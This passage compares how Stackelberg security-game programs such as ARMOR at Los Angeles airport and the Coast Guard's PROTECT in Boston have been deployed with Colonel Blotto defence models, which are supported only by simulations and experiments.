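Security agencies have used these models. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize its vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols. In 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. PROTECT allows for attackers who do not always choose their best target, which fits the laboratory evidence that people make systematic mistakes.

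The evidence for Blotto solutions instead comes from simulations, which Ferdowsi and colleagues used to test their defence of sensors, and from the experiments on students described above. Neither shows an agency using a Blotto solution to schedule its defences. Paarporn and Marden describe the framework as "practically deployable" and argue that operators can use its guarantees as soon as their problem fits the model. Their examples include Coast Guard vessels looking for traffickers and rangers protecting wildlife from poachers. But they are arguing about what the mathematics would allow, and they do not document a deployment.

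One likely reason for the difference is that patrols suit the Stackelberg model better. A patrol team is either at a terminal or not, and a schedule needs only a coverage probability for each target. A Blotto solution also requires an estimate of the attacker's budget, and it assumes that whoever commits more to a target wins it. Computing power and bandwidth come closer to meeting these conditions than patrol teams do.
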